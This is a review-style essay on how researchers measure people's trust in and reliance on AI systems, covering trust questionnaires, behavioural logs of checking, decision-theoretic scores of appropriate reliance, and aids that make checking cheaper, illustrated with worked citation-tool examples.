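The case for habit is strongest where people still went through the steps of checking. The students who opened all the readings at their usual pace hadn't decided that checking wasn't worth it, and probably neither had many of the testers who clicked "approve". They still checked, but their checks had stopped working. Long practice doesn't seem to protect against this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

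On this evidence, people seem to learn how far to trust a system mainly from the errors they notice. Successes alone raised the students' trust in the aid but did not make their checks more complete, while students who had seen it fail at the outset checked more completely for the rest of the session. If that is right, trust is hardest to keep calibrated when a system is very reliable. A user whose agent goes badly wrong once in several thousand commands may work with it for months without seeing a failure, and may by then be approving its commands without reading them.

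## How is trust in an AI system measured?

In the life-support experiments, people's trust ratings rose over a session while how often they checked the system stayed roughly flat. To find out whether checking builds trust, researchers need both the ratings and the logs of checks, and they have to decide what each one measures.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogues thirty measures from research up to June 2020, in three families. Self-report measures are mostly questionnaires. Behavioural measures record what people do with a system, and physiological measures record bodily responses such as eye movements and heart rate. To work out what each measure captures, Kohn and colleagues use a 1995 model of trust inside organisations by Mayer and co-authors. In that model, trust is an attitude that comes from a person's general propensity to trust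 and their judgement of how trustworthy the other party is. If that trust outweighs the risk the person sees, they rely on the other party, and the outcome feeds into their next judgement.

Questionnaires are meant to measure a person's judgement of the system, their propensity to trust and their attitude. Behaviour mostly reflects the later step, when the person takes the risk of relying on the system, so questionnaire answers and behaviour logs can differ without either being wrong.

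### Twelve statements about a system

The most widely used published questionnaire is a 12-item scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury from 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves underhandedly, its actions will have a harmful outcome, and the person is suspicious of it or wary of it. The other seven express trust: the person is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and the system is dependable, is reliable, has integrity and provides security.

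Some of these statements fit AI tools awkwardly. For example, a person who has used a bad chatbot every day for a year should score high on familiarity. Most of the other statements describe what the system is like, so they measure whether people judge it trustworthy at least as much as whether they are willing to depend on it.

Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust ratings were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −.95, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the five negative items and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot explained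 that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000.

Trust and distrust now correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of perfect. A statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, but still missed the target on one of the usual indices. Its score was .103, compared with .157 for the one-factor model, where lower is better and the target was below .06. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

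They also acknowledge that the second factor may have nothing to do with distrust. All five distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or skim, and this alone can produce a second factor. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, again found two factors in a study of 270 people, but they used the same items, so the same doubt applies. In their analysis, the statement "I am wary of the system" did not belong clearly to either factor. Its loading (a measure of how closely an item follows a factor) was .40 on one and .48 on the other. This matters for checking because, of the items on the scale, this one probably comes closest to describing the state of mind of someone who checks.

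A single averaged score can mislead. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. This person combines high trust with high distrust, which they see as the best state to be in. An average would put this person in the middle of the scale, along with someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. A researcher could also tell these two people apart by asking about poems and references in separate questions. One dimension might then be enough, but with either approach the researcher has to name the task.

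This validation shows only that the scale responds to errors people notice. Any adult watching the videos can see that 50 is not bigger than 5000, so nobody had to check anything to tell which chatbot was bad. If a chatbot invented a reference, its rating would presumably stay high until somebody looked the reference up.

### One question, or twenty-two

Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measured trust with questions they had written themselves, usually a single one such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" An earlier review they cite found that custom rating scales made up 31% of the measures it covered. Custom questions make studies hard to compare, and small changes in wording can change what people are answering. For example, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) includes a question about whether participants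 would trust the AI system more than other humans. A participant who trusts the system a great deal, but trusts people slightly more, would have to answer no.

Short questions do have an advantage, because long questionnaires are disruptive. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of mental workload in which one question worked as well as a standard six-item scale, while repeatedly filling in the six items raised people's workload by 18%. Nobody had made the same comparison thoroughly for trust. Kohn and colleagues suggest taking short items from a tested scale instead of writing new ones.

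Chatbots have prompted longer scales too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that older questionnaires cover whether a machine works but miss the social side of talking to one. They started with 72 statements from earlier scales and from interviews, gave them to 1,546 people in China and the United States, and kept 22. A second sample of 1,426 people confirmed four factors, with good fit on the usual indices:

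- Affective trust, with items such as "AI is my close friend".
- Competence trust, such as "I can trust the information presented to me by AI".
- Benevolence and integrity, such as confidence that the AI would not discuss one's concerns with others.
- Perceived risk, which reuses four of Jian's five distrust statements and adds one about interaction being risky. The statement about being wary is the one missing.

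Sun and colleagues then sorted the second sample into six profiles. Just over half (53.7%) scored high on all three kinds of trust and low on perceived risk. Another 3.7% scored high on both trust and perceived risk. This gives some support for treating the two as separate, though the wording problem remains.

None of the 22 statements is about checking. A researcher who opens every paper her citation tool lists and a colleague who pastes in the references without reading them could both agree that the AI is reliable and performs its role very well, and so end up in the same profile.

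One questionnaire measures something close to checking. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) wrote ten items on people's attitudes to using and monitoring automation when they are busy, and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two groups, one about easing workload and one about monitoring. Only the monitoring items were related to how often people said they would monitor a system in a set of imagined scenarios, with an absolute correlation of .42. The result makes sense, but the scenarios also relied on self-report, and people may not monitor as much as they say.

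### What people do

Behavioural measures avoid that problem. The table sets out five common ones, roughly in the order in which they occur.

| Measure | What researchers record | When it occurs | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Whether the person hands over a task they could do themselves | Before there is any output | Handing over shows trust |
| Verification | Whether, or how much, the person checks the output | Between output and decision | Checking shows distrust |
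| Decision time | How long the person takes to accept or reject the output | Between output and decision | A quick decision shows trust |
| Agreement rate | Share of decisions that match the AI's recommendation | At the decision | Agreement shows trust |
| Switching rate | Share of disagreements in which the person gives up their own first answer for the AI's | At the decision, after an unaided first answer | Switching shows trust |

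Kohn and colleagues place nearly all behavioural measures at the risk-taking step of the model. Delegation is the strongest signal, since the person gives up control without having seen an answer. Agreement is weaker, because people also agree with an AI when they already thought the same thing. Suppose someone's first answer matches the AI's on 80 of 100 questions. If she never changes her mind, her agreement rate is 80%, though the AI has not influenced her. If she adopts its answer on 10 of the other 20, her agreement rate rises only to 90%, but her switching rate is 50%. Researchers can measure switching only if people answer before they see the AI's answer, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rare in ordinary work.

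Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Researchers treat a quick decision to accept a recommendation as a sign of trust. But when an alarm concerns a task the automation normally handles, they have taken a slow response as the sign of trust, because someone who relies on the automation is less ready to step in. The evidence for this second interpretation is mixed.

AI researchers also use the trust game from economics. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, participants had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The AI received triple the points sent and decided how many to return. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Sending points under those rules takes some faith in the AI's generosity, whereas the user of a citation tool needs the references to be right,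 so a person could reasonably send nothing to an AI whose references she would accept.

All these behaviours also have causes other than trust, such as lack of time, so Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a questionnaire.

Physiological measures of trust are the least settled. The most common is eye tracking, in which researchers record how often and how long someone looks at the part of the screen where the automation is working. They treat more looking as less trust, so eye tracking in effect measures how much people check the automation. Sweating and heart rate respond to stress, which trust might reduce, but an easy task might reduce it too. Kohn and colleagues advise against relying on either sweating or heart rate as a main measure. Brain recordings can detect surprise when a machine makes a mistake, but they need special equipment and trained staff, and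 their use for measuring trust in automation is still exploratory.

### Asking more than once

A single score taken after the work is finished cannot show whether trust grew or fell along the way. If two people both end at 60 out of 100, one may have risen from 30 and the other fallen from 90. In the second life-support experiment, a rating taken only at the end would have recorded the drop in trust after the aid's last mistake but missed the rise before it.

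A final trust score also reflects both what people learned about the system and how trusting they already were. Yang and colleagues had people rate their trust after each of 40 trials and fill in the Jian scale at the end. The rating after the last trial depended on both the aid's reliability and people's general propensity to trust.

Researchers can ask people about their trust repeatedly in several ways. One is to ask only whether it has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last time. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three items for use during a task, and found that the short version responded to differences in an AI's trustworthiness and predicted whether people *intended* to rely on it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a 14-item scale at five points in a robot experiment. Kohn and colleagues favour frequent sampling,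 so that researchers can analyse the whole curve of trust over time. However, asking about trust every few minutes interrupts people and may itself prompt them to check more.

Software can also estimate trust from behaviour without asking the user each time. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that updates an estimate of the user's trust during the conversation, and ran it for 144 steps over fifteen sessions. The estimate depends mainly on whether the user accepts or rejects each output, and less on the user's own ratings. The paper sets these weights at 70% and 30%, but a later step in the calculation changes them to about 85% and 15%. The behavioural part treats someone who reads a source before accepting an answer the same as someone who accepts it at once, so the estimate does not distinguish trust that came from checking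 from trust that came from anything else.

### One log, two readings

Researchers could include checks in such an estimate, but they would have to decide whether a check should raise or lower it. Kohn and colleagues call double-checking "an indication of distrust", and they treat taking over from a machine the same way. On the view that people construct trust through verification, however, checking produces trust, and on the constitutive version of that view, checking is part of trust itself.

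Suppose the citation tool gives the researcher 40 references over a month and she opens 20, while her colleague opens none of his 40. The same log can be read in three ways. By the standard scoring, she is fairly distrustful and he trusts the tool completely. By the construction account, only she has real trust, and his confidence rests on something else. Merritt and colleagues point to a third reading, in which researchers compare the number of checks with the number the situation called for. On that reading, he may be complacent, and whether she is too depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious its errors are.

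Four further pieces of information would narrow this down.

The order of the checks is the easiest information to get, and it can distinguish between three histories that all have a verification rate of 50%. If she opened the first 20 references and none of the rest, she may have built up trust and then relied on it. If she opened none of the first 20 and all of the rest, something probably shook her trust in the middle of the month. If she opened every second reference throughout, she may be following a rule or a habit that has little to do with how much she trusts the tool.

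The results of the checks also matter. If the first 20 references were all sound, her stopping fits the construction account well. If four of them were false and she stopped anyway, the checks did not build her trust in the tool, and she more likely stopped because of a deadline or boredom.

The meaning of a falling verification rate also depends on what she did with the output afterwards. If she cited the last 20 references unread, she was relying on the tool. But if she stopped opening references because she had stopped using them, she had lost trust in the tool, and the standard scoring would wrongly count this as an increase in trust.

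Finally, the researcher would need to know which references she opened. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who use AI to describe images and read text aloud, found that they checked text less often than other kinds of output, but wanted confirmation from a sighted person or several AI tools for medication labels, test dates and medical reports. Someone who checks mainly medication labels does so because a mistake there could do more harm, and she may trust the AI to read a label as much as she trusts it to read a menu. *Alignment Debt* (2025) separates whether people check at all from how many sources they consult when they do. That distinction would help here, because otherwise one careful look at a medicine bottle by a sighted friend could count for less than three glances at a menu.

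People choose when to check, so someone may check out of suspicion and then trust the system more once the output passes. In a survey taken at one moment, the suspicion would link checking with low trust and the clean results would link it with high trust, so the two effects could roughly cancel. That may be one reason *Verification Without Distrust* found a correlation of .01 between checking and trust. The same survey gives a small hint that the standard scoring is also wrong to count intervention as distrust. People who said they ask the chatbot to rework its answers, tell it when it is wrong, or want to approve its actions reported slightly more trust, with correlations around .2, but these shrank and lost statistical significance when calculated from rank order.

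An experiment could separate the effect of checking on trust from the effect of trust on checking. Researchers would give everyone the same outputs, randomly choose who has to check them, and ask about trust before and after. Any difference between the groups in how trust changed would then be an effect of checking, since low trust did not influence who checked.

### Recording what children did

*Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used checking as its main outcome. The researchers recruited twelve children aged 8 to 10 to play a biology game with an AI helper. At each key point, the child read a card and formed a judgement, and then the helper offered a partly correct suggestion. The child could accept it, question it or look for more evidence, and could then work with the AI to correct it using clues from the game. The researchers coded each child's path through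 these choices from the game's logs and used a trust rating only as a supplement.

In eleven valid sessions, one child accepted the AI's suggestion, three looked for evidence, five questioned the suggestion and two made no choice. Nine sessions reached the stage of correcting the AI. The researchers also coded the children's reasons for questioning. One child simply disagreed, three identified what was wrong with the idea, and one pointed to evidence in the game. Counting only how many children questioned the AI would have hidden these differences. After the game, the children gave the AI a middling 3.3 for trust and 4.8 for awareness that it can make mistakes. From the trust rating alone, the researchers would have learned very little about what the children did.

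The study also compared a friendly helper, a tool-like one, and one that switched between the two styles. All four children with the friendly helper questioned it, while evidence-seeking was more common with the tool-like one. There were too few children for this to mean much, and the group sizes are inconsistent. Each group was meant to have four children, but the reported choices imply five with the tool-like helper and two with the switching one.

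The game has two limits as a measure of checking. It gave the children the options, so it cannot show whether they would have thought of checking by themselves. And because the suggestion was always partly wrong, the game cannot distinguish children who question everything from those who question only what deserves it.

Liu and colleagues' switching helper turned each child's words, choices, actions and response times into a trust score, which it blended with the score from the previous round. The helper became more tool-like when the score indicated over-reliance and friendlier when it indicated too little reliance. But Liu and colleagues also write that it became more tool-like when a child expressed doubt or searched for evidence. For one score to produce that response in both cases, searching for evidence would have to move the score in the same direction as relying too much. The researchers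 wisely state that the system does not claim to measure what children feel, but the helper still has to act on the score.

### The least a researcher should record

At a minimum, a study of trust and checking needs a short trust rating and a log of every output. Participants rate their trust in the system for a named task, such as finding references, before they start, several times during the work and at the end. Items from a tested scale are better than new ones. The log records the time of each output, whether the person checked it and against what, what the check found, what the person then did with the output, how much an error would have mattered, and whether the output was correct. Without that last item, nobody can judge whether the person's reliance was appropriate.

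This takes more work than a survey, but a reasonable amount, since software can log most of it. Recording what each check found is harder. A log shows that someone opened a paper, but the life-support experiments showed how little such a record can mean. For a sample of checks, the researcher should therefore stop and ask the person what they saw.

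## How can one tell whether reliance is appropriate?

To judge a person's reliance, a researcher mostly needs a log of each output, what the person did with it and whether it was correct. The researcher still has to choose how to score the log, and practice varies. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered ten years of research and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, which people also confuse with appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Eight of them reported how often participants agreed with the AI, which is easy to count.

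### Following the AI 70% of the time

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use ten yes/no decisions to explain why an agreement rate reveals little about whether reliance is appropriate. An AI recommends an answer for each decision and is right on seven. A person who follows seven of its recommendations has an agreement rate of 70%, whichever seven she follows. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the other three, all ten of her decisions are right, but if she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are.

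A user who follows seven of an AI's ten recommendations isn't necessarily relying on it appropriately, even if the AI is 70% accurate. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad and picks the seven at random, she will be right on 58% of decisions on average, whereas following all ten would give her 70%.

A researcher who also knows the AI's accuracy can tell from a low enough agreement rate that a person is doing worse than the AI would alone. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations must do worse, however well she chooses which ones to follow. Above 80%, she may do better or worse.

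Suppose the researcher with the citation tool also uses it to judge papers. She reads each abstract and decides whether the paper supports her claim. The tool then gives its verdict, labeled high or low confidence, and she can keep her answer or switch. They disagree on 100 papers, and since the answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time. The tool labels 60 of its verdicts on these papers high confidence, and 54 of those are right. It labels the other 40 low confidence, and 10 of those are right. She switches to the tool's answer on 55 of the high-confidence papers and 25 of the low-confidence ones. Within each group, whether she switches is unrelated to whether the tool is right.

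She therefore follows the tool 80 times out of 100, and the tool is right 64 times. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone with those two figures could get anywhere from 44 to 84 answers right.

### Scoring each disagreement

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two scores that help show whether reliance is appropriate, and about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person ended up with the right answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

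In the example, the tool gives correct advice 64 times. On average the researcher follows 49.5 of the 54 correct high-confidence verdicts (55 × 0.9) and 6.25 of the 10 correct low-confidence ones (25 × 0.25). That makes 55.75 of 64, or 87%. She resists wrong advice 0.5 times in the high-confidence group and 11.25 times in the low-confidence group, which makes 11.75 of 36, or 33%. Altogether she gets 67.5 papers right. (The fractions are averages over many sets of 100 disagreements.)

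Like the switching rate, both scores require the person to give a first answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that giving a first answer may make people cling to it.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, because the AI may not have influenced the person. An older approach, which ten of the 22 experiments follow, looks only at the advice and the final answer. If the researcher and the tool both wrongly think that a paper supports her claim, the older approach counts this as overreliance, although the tool did not change her mind. Leaving such cases out makes sense for measuring the effect of the advice, but less for studying checking, because people may be least likely to check a mistake that they share with the AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites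 earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less.

Either score is easy to maximise alone. Someone who always follows the AI gets 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse. It helps to compare how often a person follows right advice and wrong advice. The researcher followed 87% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong, so she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, and all of that ability comes from the confidence label.

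The same comparison suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Among those who saw only the verdict, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these people followed wrong advice 28% of the time and right advice only 30% of the time, so they were almost equally reluctant to switch whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also saw the influential words followed 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong, a wider gap, though the rise from 30% to 39% was only just statistically significant.

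Two other experiments show why reliance on correct and incorrect advice should be measured separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, as one would expect if people simply followed the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the paper concludes that the gain is not evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect.

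Schemmer and colleagues also offer a yes/no definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Their hotel review participants did not meet this standard. The researcher does, since her 67.5 is higher than the tool's 64 and the 36 she would have got by keeping all her first answers. (Papers on which she and the tool agree don't affect this comparison, provided she keeps the shared answer.) But the standard is a low one for her, since she meets it while accepting two-thirds of the tool's wrong advice.

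### Was it a mistake or bad luck?

Case-level scores depend on hindsight. Suppose the researcher knows that high-confidence verdicts are right nine times out of ten and follows one that turns out to be wrong. Her choice is scored as overreliance, although it was the best one available to her. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast. If the forecast justified taking it, the decision was right even if the day stayed dry. Fok and Weld (2023) drew the same distinction for AI advice, between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it.

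In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the strategy idea to measure reliance. They treat each disagreement as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The table shows this comparison for the 100 papers.

| Policy | High-confidence verdicts followed (of 60) | Low-confidence verdicts followed (of 40) | Right answers (of 100) | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
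|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 60 | 40 | 64 | 100% | 0% |
| The researcher | 55 | 25 | 67.5 | 87% | 33% |
| Best policy that follows the tool 80 times | 60 | 20 | 74 | 92% | 42% |
| Best policy | 60 | 0 | 84 | 84% | 83% |

The best policy is to follow every high-confidence verdict and no low-confidence one, which gives 84 right answers. (This matches the upper limit from Schoeffer and colleagues' formula only by coincidence.) Under this policy, the researcher would follow 84% of the correct advice instead of 87%. Scoring each case separately would count six cases of overreliance and ten of underreliance, but someone who saw only the abstract and the label could have avoided those 16 errors only by luck.

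Guo and colleagues' baseline is the better of two simple rules, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, which here gives 64. The gap between 64 and 84 is the most the researcher could gain by combining her judgement with the tool's, and they measure losses in units of that gap.

Reliance loss measures the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. The researcher follows the tool 80 times instead of 60, and even an ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 80 times would get only 74 right. Her reliance loss is therefore (84 − 74) / 20, or 0.50. Discrimination loss measures the accuracy lost by following the AI on the wrong cases. She rejects five high-confidence verdicts and accepts 25 low-confidence ones, which lowers her score from 74 to 67.5. Her discrimination loss is (74 − 67.5) / 20, or 0.325. The remaining 0.175 of the gap is her gain over always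 following the tool.

For people who follow an AI too often or too seldom overall, Guo and colleagues suggest correcting their general idea of it, for example by making sure they understand how accurate it is. People who follow it on the wrong cases need help spotting where it is likely to fail. The researcher's bigger loss is reliance loss, but advising her to follow the tool less would do harm unless someone also told her on which cases. If she cut back from 80 to 60 evenly across both groups, her reliance loss would be zero, but her discrimination loss would be about 1.2 and she would get only 59.6 right, which is worse than she does now and worse than always following the tool. If she took all 20 from the low-confidence group, she would get 77.5 right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

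Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and co-authors, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as good as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and co-authors suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it too often but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so advising them to trust the AI less would have helped little there too. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the best policy hardly improved on always following it, so the experiment could not measure how well people and the AI complement each other.

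The best policy is easy to find in the example because the label has only two values. When every case is a different text, no one can count how often the AI is right on cases of the same kind. Guo and colleagues therefore used an upper limit on the best policy's performance, which in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows every answer, and confirmed their conclusions with a lower limit that groups similar cases. The choice of limit can change the diagnosis. With the upper limit, the best policy in the example would get 100 right, or 84 if it had to follow the tool 80 times. The gap would be 36, the researcher's reliance loss 0.44 and her discrimination loss 0.46, so discrimination would now look like the slightly bigger problem.

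Checking also changes what the best policy can achieve, because it adds information. Suppose the researcher can always settle the question by reading the whole paper instead of the abstract. If she does so for all 40 low-confidence disagreements and follows the tool on the rest, she gets 94 right instead of 84, or one more right answer for every four papers read. Reading the 60 high-confidence papers would gain her one for every ten. If a wrong verdict loses her an hour and reading a paper takes ten minutes, each check saves her an average of 15 minutes in the low-confidence group and 6 in the high-confidence group, before counting the reading time. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, she should read only the low-confidence papers. Her reliance would then be appropriate even though six of the verdicts she followed unchecked were wrong.

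### What the person had been told

The best policy depends on what the person knows and what she is trying to achieve. The researcher can follow the best policy only if she knows that low-confidence verdicts are right a quarter of the time. If the tool only displays the words "low confidence", she might reasonably guess that these verdicts are right 60% of the time, and then following them would make sense. Her reliance loss of 0.50 would still correctly measure what she lost, but it wouldn't show that she had reasoned badly.

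Hullman and colleagues argue that experimenters can conclude that people decided badly only if those people were given enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible answers, the choices open to them, how the experimenters will score those choices, and enough about the AI to estimate how likely it is to be right in a given case. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine had right answers to score against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

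One of their illustrations is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight with help from an AI that predicts delays. The experimenters tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is equally accurate on late and on-time flights. If half of all flights are late, a delay warning is right 80% of the time. If one flight in twenty is late, it is right only 17% of the time, because most warnings are then for on-time flights. A participant who ignores the warning could therefore be underrelying on the AI or making the right choice, and she cannot tell which.

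The hotel review experiment has the same weakness. The AI was right on 86% of ordinary reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly eight, because they needed plenty of wrong advice to measure self-reliance. On those 16 reviews, though, the AI's verdict carried no information about whether a review was fake. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and gave them feedback only on two practice reviews. A participant who sensibly assumed that the AI was reasonably good, and followed it, would have scored badly.

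Incentives can cause a similar problem. Only seven of the 39 experiments judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Many paid a flat fee, which may lead participants to reasonably decide that looking carefully at each case isn't worth the effort.

Hullman and colleagues do not assume that people are perfectly rational, and they accept that experiments without this information can still compare conditions. If people do better with an AI than without it, the AI helped, whatever they knew. But the experimenters can't claim that people without the AI made bad decisions. Raees and Papangelis raise another doubt, about who takes part. Twenty of their 22 experiments used lay people, and almost half set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew about. If crowd workers accept bad advice on an unfamiliar task, that is weak evidence about how specialists check an AI in their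 own field.

### Questions without an answer key

So far, every question has had a right answer that the experimenter knew. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust far beyond such cases. They describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. Benk and Sokol ask what anyone can learn from his trust in the tool about how good his decision was.

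They object that trust calibration assumes one can establish whether the AI's output was correct. One can measure which path is shorter, but not which one won't end in an injury. Calibration also assumes that the person's goals stay the same, which gives a fixed standard for judging the AI. But people often work out what they want while deciding, and the AI can influence what they settle on. Finally, calibration assumes that everyone has agreed on what the decision is about. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker, and a study that records only whether he followed the recommendation misses these options.

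Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small worlds, where the possible outcomes are known or knowable, and large worlds, where they are not. They note that the statistician Leonard Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply his own theory of rational choice to large worlds. Guo and colleagues' method rests on that kind of theory, and Benk and Sokol say it works only when the decision problem is already settled. They add that many experiments turn large-world problems into artificial small-world ones to have something to score.

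The hiking example is less damaging to calibration than it looks. The tool correctly identified the shorter path. If the hiker made a mistake, it was to treat this as an answer about which path was safer. Lee and See's idea of specificity, that trust should be tied to a particular function, already covers that mistake. The injury doesn't settle whether relying on the tool was appropriate, just as a dry day doesn't settle whether taking an umbrella was sensible.

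The point about changing goals is harder to answer. Suppose the researcher asks the citation tool to suggest lines of research for a review, and after an hour she thinks of her subject in terms of the four lines it suggested. She finds its later lists of papers excellent because they fit those lines. She is judging the tool by a standard it helped to create, and comparing her trust with its accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Moral and personal advice raises similar difficulties because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, such questions may have no single correct answer. The cross-cultural study of moral advice that Everett and colleagues describe can't show whether people relied on the AI too much, because its questions have no agreed answer.

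Hullman and colleagues would call research on such questions descriptive. Researchers can study what people value and how they decide, but should not grade the decisions. Benk and Sokol reply that this ties the field to a conception of decision-making that excludes the situations of most interest. Their objection seems too harsh, because Hullman and colleagues exclude only the grading. Anyone who wants to say that the hiker decided badly needs some standard, and Hullman and colleagues accept standards other than their own if somebody defends them with equal rigour. Benk and Sokol suggest asking how well the way the person set up the decision represented his goals, and whether his strategy for making it was suitable. But they have not turned this into a measure, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after the injury.

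Open-ended work also contains many closed questions. There is no answer key for whether a literature review takes the right approach, but whether each paper it cites exists has a definite answer, and so, usually, does whether that paper supports the sentence citing it. Guo and colleagues' method can still be used on those questions.

### Scoring the check instead of the answer

When the correct answer is unknown, a researcher could still judge how the person checked. Some of this is observable, such as whether the person consulted a source other than the AI, whether that source bore on the claim, and whether they checked most carefully where an error was most likely or would do the most harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded whether participants based their decisions on the AI's explanation or on the underlying evidence. Those who used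 the explanations more often tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence tended to report relying on it less. An agreement rate would not distinguish the two habits when they led to the same answer.

The life-support experiments show the danger of such a score. Students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis would have received full marks for thoroughness. Manzey and colleagues knew the diagnosis was wrong only because they had planted the error themselves. A process score therefore has to be validated first on tasks with known answers, and even then it may not be valid on tasks without them.

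Someone can also rely on a tool appropriately without checking every answer. The researcher who follows high-confidence verdicts without reading the papers is being sensible if she has tested enough of those verdicts before. Any judgment of how she relied on the tool therefore has to consider her past checks as well as the stakes. This makes careless reliance easier to show than appropriate reliance. A person who has never checked a tool, knows of nobody who has, and uses its output where an error would be serious has relied on it carelessly, even if the output happens to be right.

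Planted errors can test how well someone checks open-ended work. Before the researcher sees the tool's draft of a literature review, a colleague could swap two of its 40 references for real papers that don't support the text, and delete a well-known study that contradicts it. She would agree to this beforehand but not know which draft contained the changes. What she finds gives an estimate of how often she catches false support and omissions, although nobody can score the review as a whole. Planted errors can't test whether the tool changed what she wanted from the review. For that, she could write down her aims before she starts and reread them at the end. If her aims have changed, she has to decide for herself whether she had good reasons.

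## What makes people check more, or check better?

A colleague who pastes in AI-generated references unread might check them if checking took less time, if something made him pause before using them, if he knew which ones were doubtful, or if he had practised spotting bad ones. Researchers have tested aids of all four kinds. An aid that increases checking can still fail, because people who become more suspicious may reject correct output as well as incorrect output.

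### Cheaper checks

Designers hoped that explanations would stop people from following wrong advice, but experiments mostly failed to find this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments had covered only cases where checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, and both took a lot. People gain little by checking in such cases. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes defences against manipulative chatbots, the 2022 paper's five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. In a maze, for example, finding the way out may take minutes, but checking a route that someone has already drawn takes seconds.

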